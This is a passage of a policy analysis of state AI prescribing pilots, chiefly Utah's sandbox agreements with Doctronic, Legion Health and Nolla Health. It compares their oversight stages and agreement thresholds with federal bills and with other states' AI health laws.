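The Healthy Technology Act, H.R. 238, would address the licensed-practitioner rule by adding one paragraph to section 353(b), reproduced in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). AI would count as a "practitioner licensed by law" if both a state had authorised it, under a statute, to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

This bill probably wouldn't legalise Utah's pilot, because Doctronic doesn't seem to qualify. The company's permission to renew particular drugs comes from a contract. Utah could argue that it signed the contract under a statute, which may be enough for the bill's first condition. But the second condition is FDA authorisation, which Utah law can't provide and Doctronic isn't known to have. Quarles notes that the Act could displace state programmes like this one, while still leaving states some say over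 how AI prescribes within their borders.

Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is "at minimum, unsettled" until Congress acts. That is reasonable, though a pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means. The bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, so Doctronic could argue that AI can already qualify under existing law.

The U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which Senator Ted Cruz introduced that September, would extend Utah's method to the federal government. A company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to temporarily waive federal rules that stand in the way of an AI product. The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency missed the deadline, the White House office would presume that it had no objection. Waivers could last up to ten years, according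 to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), compared with one to three years in Utah.

The FDA would have to weigh the benefits of an AI prescriber against the risk of injury or death, and could deny a waiver. But the bill lets the company appeal to the director of the White House office, who can grant it anyway. The programme's four listed purposes are developing AI, expanding economic opportunities, creating jobs and encouraging innovation, and the bill mentions patient safety only as a risk to weigh.

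The bill would help Doctronic less than its name suggests because it covers agency rules and guidance, not statutes. Statutes contain both the requirement for a licensed practitioner's prescription and the basic requirements for FDA review of devices. A waiver could free the company from many of the FDA's detailed regulations under those statutes, but Congress would still have to change section 353(b) before an AI could clearly prescribe in its own right.

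Neither bill had left its first committee by mid-2026. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists that bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Legisletter's *S. 2750* shows no action on the SANDBOX Act since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

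## How the approach has spread in Utah and other states

Utah's first AI pilot in healthcare, which came before Doctronic's, let ElizaChat introduce its mental-health app in stages in participating school districts, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Access, rural healthcare and work retention are priorities* (2026) describes a dental pilot that tests whether hygienists who use AI can make some diagnoses without a dentist. In that pilot, a licensed hygienist still makes the diagnosis. Doctronic's agreement went further by letting software make a decision that the law reserved for a prescriber.

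Utah has since signed four more agreements that could eventually let software make clinical decisions by itself.

| Company | Task | Main exclusions | Review stages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | Controlled substances, injectables, new drugs, dose changes | Before sending, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group; afterwards, for 1,000 patients; then 5–10% a month | Live since December 2025; in Phase One when last reported |
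| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, new drugs, dose changes | Before sending, for 250 requests; afterwards, for 1,000; then a monthly sample | Signed in mid-March 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels | Oral drugs, severe acne, under-18s, pregnancy, breastfeeding | Before sending, for 100 patients; afterwards, for 500; then a weekly sample | Launched in autumn 2026 |
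| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Controlled substances, new drugs, dose changes | Before sending at first; direct to the pharmacy once it meets its benchmarks | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Plan pelvic-floor exercises and care for adult women | Anything beyond assessment, symptom screening, conservative exercises and related care tools | Human oversight at launch; possibly none later | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |

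### Legion Health and psychiatric drugs

Legion's AI renews drugs such as selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common type of antidepressant. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reports that the state signed the agreement in mid-March and posted it about two weeks later. Announcing Doctronic's had taken ten weeks.

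The system must immediately pass a patient to a human clinician if the patient asks for one or if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These rules address real dangers of antidepressants, but they depend on the system detecting the problem. Someone in the early stages of mania may feel unusually well and report no symptoms, and people often hide suicidal thoughts even from doctors.

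Doctronic can also renew SSRIs such as sertraline. Its contract has general rules for escalation but doesn't list suicidal thoughts or mania as hard stops. Two people in Provo could therefore renew the same antidepressant through different state-approved systems, and only one system would have to follow explicit rules about suicide.

The review standards differ even more. Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two agreements. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's contract sets no required agreement rate, and its AI's 91% rate in the first five months would mean about 22 disagreements in 250 requests. The rate is 97% when a second physician's opinion is counted, which is still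 below both of Legion's thresholds.

The same comparison describes the two programmes as having "consistent safety standards". Both ban controlled substances and phase their review. But if both companies count agreement in the same way, a system with Doctronic's performance could not leave the first stage under Legion's terms. Legion may find its threshold easier to reach because its list is narrower and its hard stops remove many difficult cases.

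The Office justifies the pilot by pointing out that most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care. Legion can help few of them directly because it may only renew existing prescriptions. It could help the others indirectly if psychiatrists spent the time they saved on new patients.

### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

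Nolla's AI is permitted to diagnose patients and choose their first treatment, which none of the renewal pilots allow. An adult in Utah uploads photos of their face and answers questions in an app called Nolla Derm. The AI then selects a treatment from a set pre-approved by clinicians, such as topical tretinoin, clindamycin or azelaic acid. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

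Whether a first prescription is more dangerous than a renewal depends on the drug and the patient. A wrongly chosen acne cream will usually cause irritation or not work, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes the acne drugs with the most serious risks, including isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects. The larger risk is probably a wrong diagnosis, because rosacea and some infections can look like acne. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. Like Doctronic's figure, this one measures agreement with clinicians. It doesn't show whether the patients' skin improved.

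Published accounts of Nolla's review stages conflict. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, and that physicians then review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. The Office's answers describe two independent physicians in the first stage and weekly reviews in the second. The Office also requires at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before a company can advance. The first 100 patients would probably not provide that many cases. If the first stage does cover only 100 patients, the AI could complete it with a perfect record even if it misses a hard stop in 3% of cases overall.

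Nolla is also in a weaker position than Doctronic under federal device law because it uses photographs. The FDA's exclusion for decision-support software doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so Nolla probably can't use that exclusion, even while a physician approves every prescription.

The Nolla contract corrects several weaknesses in Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla had to submit those terms for review before launch, whereas the Office objected to Doctronic's terms only months after launch. The new contract also lets Nolla share data with Office-vetted auditors, with identifying details removed from individual records. Its 12-month term starts when the service opens to customers, whereas more than a month of Doctronic's term passed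 before its service went live.

The newer contract is looser in other ways. Nolla may make factual public statements about the agreement, as long as they don't imply the state's endorsement, while Doctronic needs written consent to mention its agreement in promotional material. Nolla may also advertise products to patients during a session if it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship. Even with a label, a patient who has just received a diagnosis from an app may find it hard to tell its medical advice from its advertising.

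Nolla's pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027, but the law behind the sandbox expires on 1 July that year. The pilot can complete its first term only if the Legislature extends the law.

### What Utah changed after the dispute

Utah has strengthened its checks on AI pilots since the Medical Board's letter of April 2026, but some of the improvements were already under way. The state had agreed on Legion's numeric thresholds a month earlier. The Legislature's 2026 amendments, which require the Office to audit participants, also predate the letter. The Better Utah Institute, which tracks state legislation, records that the amendments passed the House 69 to 0 and the Senate 28 to 0, and that the governor signed them on 18 March. Board members complained to the Office's director in person the next day.

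In the clearest response to the dispute, the Board's AI working group now meets regularly with the Office, which presents proposals to the group and to other relevant licensing boards before approving them. In its published answers, the Office describes the Board as "well placed to tell us where a pilot's oversight is thin". But the Office could still approve a proposal that every member of the working group opposed.

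The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also confirms that Doctronic's formulary no longer includes flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug it had proposed removing, or butalbital, the barbiturate in a headache medicine.

The Office has also assembled a group of outside advisers on healthcare. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists 21 members, including physicians, lawyers, a state legislator and a venture capitalist. They review proposals, suggest safeguards and help decide what evidence the state should require, but the Office "makes every decision about whether a pilot goes forward". The network provides medical expertise that the Office's staff lacked. Doctors still don't have the independent authority that the Board wanted, because the Office chooses which advice to follow.

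Outside evaluators are the newest addition. Third parties approved by the Office will now assess the clinical and technical claims in each new proposal. The Office also describes auditing firms and academic health organisations that examine decision logs and stress-test the systems' safeguards after launch. An evaluator who tries to make a system fail can find problems that would not appear in a company's own monthly report. The value of their work will depend largely on who pays the evaluators and whether the state publishes their findings, and the Office has not made either clear.

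As part of this effort, the Office signed contracts with Utah's two best-known health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Many people who use the AI pilots are presumably also patients of these systems, which hold their laboratory results and hospital records. With patients' consent, researchers there could check whether an AI renewal conflicted with a kidney test, or whether the patient later came to hospital with a bleed, which Doctronic's own physicians can't do. It isn't clear whether the contracts provide for this.

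The arrangement has a possible conflict of interest. Eight of the 21 advisory network members work for one of the two systems, so colleagues of the evaluators may have helped decide which products to approve. The systems might also lose appointments to direct-to-consumer services, or buy similar software themselves. These interests could bias evaluations in opposite directions. There is no sign that they have affected any decision, but Utah could reduce the risk by publishing each evaluator's financial ties.

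The Office will need the help. If all of the roughly 40 proposals Utah mentioned to the Medical Board became full proposals of 20 to 50 pages, reviewers would have about 800 to 2,000 pages to read, and the Office expects most applicants to go through several rounds of revisions. Board members and advisers mostly have other jobs. Some of the pilots announced in October were probably among the 40, and many of the rest may never lead to a signed agreement.

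### Other states with sandboxes

The Associated Press reported in July that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, but it didn't describe a prescribing programme in either state.

Texas created its AI sandbox through House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it. A company may test a product for up to 36 months and must report every quarter. Utah's agreements can also last 36 months, but only if the Office grants two extensions.

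Texas also gives participants wider protection than Doctronic has in Utah. Under the Act, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may take action against a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived, whereas in Utah only the Division promised not to do so.

Delaware began more cautiously, with a 2025 legislative resolution that directed the state's AI commission to design a sandbox for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Government Technology's *Utah Looks to AI to Make Prescription Renewals More Efficient* describes Arizona's sandbox as one for state agencies, which lets public employees try out AI tools. That kind of sandbox does not allow a private company to prescribe.

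*Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), by the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, predicts that Arizona, Delaware and Texas may see disputes like the one between Utah's officials and its Medical Board, because those states haven't settled who oversees clinical AI. To avoid this, Texas requires approval from any agency whose rules are at stake, but Utah had a similar requirement and its Medical Board still learned about Doctronic from the news. A law requiring consultation with the medical board itself would do more to prevent such disputes.

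### Licensing bills and restrictive laws

A sandbox leaves a state's prescribing law in place and makes an exception for one company. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have instead proposed to license AI medical services permanently, often using the Cicero Institute's template. Any company that met the conditions could apply, without having to negotiate its own contract or stop after a year.

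That would be a much larger change than Utah's, because a licence is harder to revoke than a sandbox agreement. Companies would gain a stable legal position, but regulators would find it harder to respond to early signs of trouble. A state that passed such a law now would also settle the question that Utah set up its pilots to investigate.

None of the bills seems to have become law. In July, the Associated Press still described them as introduced, and the Iowa and Idaho legislatures had already ended their regular sessions for the year. Bills that failed to pass will have to be reintroduced when new sessions open in January 2027.

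Other states have restricted AI in health care, mostly in mental health. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also passed in 2025, prohibits companies from offering AI designed to do the work of a mental health professional. Legion's service would probably be illegal in Nevada.

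California adopted a narrower rule, Assembly Bill 489. Since January 2026, it has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply they hold a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. Doctronic has called its product an "AI doctor", the kind of wording the law was meant to discourage.

Texas has both loosened and tightened its rules. Its Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. A company would need the sandbox or another exemption to skip that review.

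These laws are aimed at therapy, marketing or diagnosis, and none deals specifically with prescription renewals. Ordinary prescribing law already stops an AI from authorising renewals by itself, so a legislature that does nothing about AI prescribing in effect keeps the ban.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the Utah and Texas pilot programmes may satisfy the administration's call for "minimally burdensome" oversight. A law like Illinois's is an obvious target because it singles out AI. Ordinary prescribing law would be much harder to challenge, since it applies to everyone without a licence and long predates AI.

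### A company, a pharmacy and a patient who moves

A company that needs permission from each state has to repeat much of the same work. Utah's agreements cover one named company, one product and one set of tasks, and other states have no duty to recognise them. Doctronic has physicians in all 50 states and can offer video visits nationwide, but its AI may renew prescriptions by itself only where a state allows it. Doctronic might need a different drug list in Texas, a different agreement threshold in Wyoming and human approval of every order in Illinois. Its software would have to apply the correct state's rules to each patient, and applying the wrong ones could make an otherwise correct renewal illegal.

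Quarles notes that Utah's policy raises questions for pharmacies that operate across state lines. Doctronic must send its orders to Utah pharmacies, but patients often ask to transfer a prescription to another branch. Suppose a man in Wendover, Utah, asks a pharmacist in neighbouring West Wendover, Nevada, to take over his lisinopril order. In Phase One, this is routine because a physician approved the order. In Phase Three, the pharmacist would have to decide whether Nevada recognises an order that no human authorised. Utah's agreement doesn't bind Nevada's pharmacy regulators, so a cautious pharmacist would phone Doctronic's physicians or refuse.

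Mail-order pharmacies face the same problem on a larger scale. A pharmacist in Arizona may hold a Utah licence and post tablets to Salt Lake City, but must still obey Arizona's rules. A national chain could tell its staff to fill AI renewals only in the state that permitted them, or not at all. If several chains did so, a patient with a valid renewal could have trouble finding a convenient pharmacy to fill it.

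If a woman who renews her thyroid tablets through Doctronic moves from Ogden to Boise, her next renewal will fail, because Doctronic checks a patient's location with every request. Her remaining tablets will last at most 90 days while she finds a prescriber in Idaho. That may be hard, since the service appeals most to people without a regular doctor. Her new doctor can see the pharmacy record but may not see what the AI asked or why it approved the drug, because Utah waived Doctronic's duty to make medical records available to patients. Doctronic could solve most of this by booking her a video visit with one of its Idaho physicians before her supply runs out. Students who spend the summer at home in another state would have the same difficulty every year.

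### Do states learn from each other or compete for companies?

The best argument for letting states differ is that mistakes stay small and others can learn from them. Utah's contracts support this. Doctronic's contract had no required agreement rate and no rule on liability disclaimers. Within five months, Legion's contract included a required agreement rate, and within a year, Nolla's included a rule on disclaimers. A single national rule written in October 2025 might have had the same gaps as Doctronic's contract, and they might have taken much longer to correct.

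So far, though, this is mostly evidence that Utah can learn from its own experience. For Texas or Idaho to benefit, Utah would have to publish how many cases its physicians reviewed, for which drugs, and what happened to the patients. States would also need to measure the same things. Legion's 98%, Nolla's 95% and Doctronic's 91% are hard to compare because they come from different tasks, and the companies may count disagreements differently.

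Critics fear that companies will go wherever the rules are loosest, and that states will weaken their rules to attract them. The Associated Press expects Doctronic and its competitors to expand across states with different approaches, and Daniel Aaron was referring to this expansion when he warned about losing public trust. Sandbox offices also have a reason to accommodate companies. Part of the Utah Office's job is to foster innovation, and an office with no applicants has little to show its legislature.

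Telehealth companies generally have to follow the law of the state where the patient is, so they can't escape strict rules simply by moving their headquarters. Banks, by contrast, can charge customers nationwide the interest rates that their home state allows. Doctronic is based in New York but needs Utah's permission to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah, and its Utah agreement doesn't allow it to do the same in Illinois. Patients in strict states therefore keep their protection, and a state with lax rules mostly puts its own residents at risk.

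A company can also gain more from strict oversight than from the loosest option. Doctronic wants to sell to hospitals and insurers, which will ask how the AI performed and who checked it. A year of results under close supervision would persuade them more than permission from a state that required nothing. A company with little money and no plans to sell to hospitals would have less reason to want that supervision.

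The danger grows over time. A company could gain thousands of satisfied users in a permissive state, then cite them to argue for similar rules elsewhere before anyone had studied the patients who did badly. States could guard against this with almost no effort by requiring a company to disclose every serious incident and failed benchmark from other states when it applies, so that it can't present only its best results.
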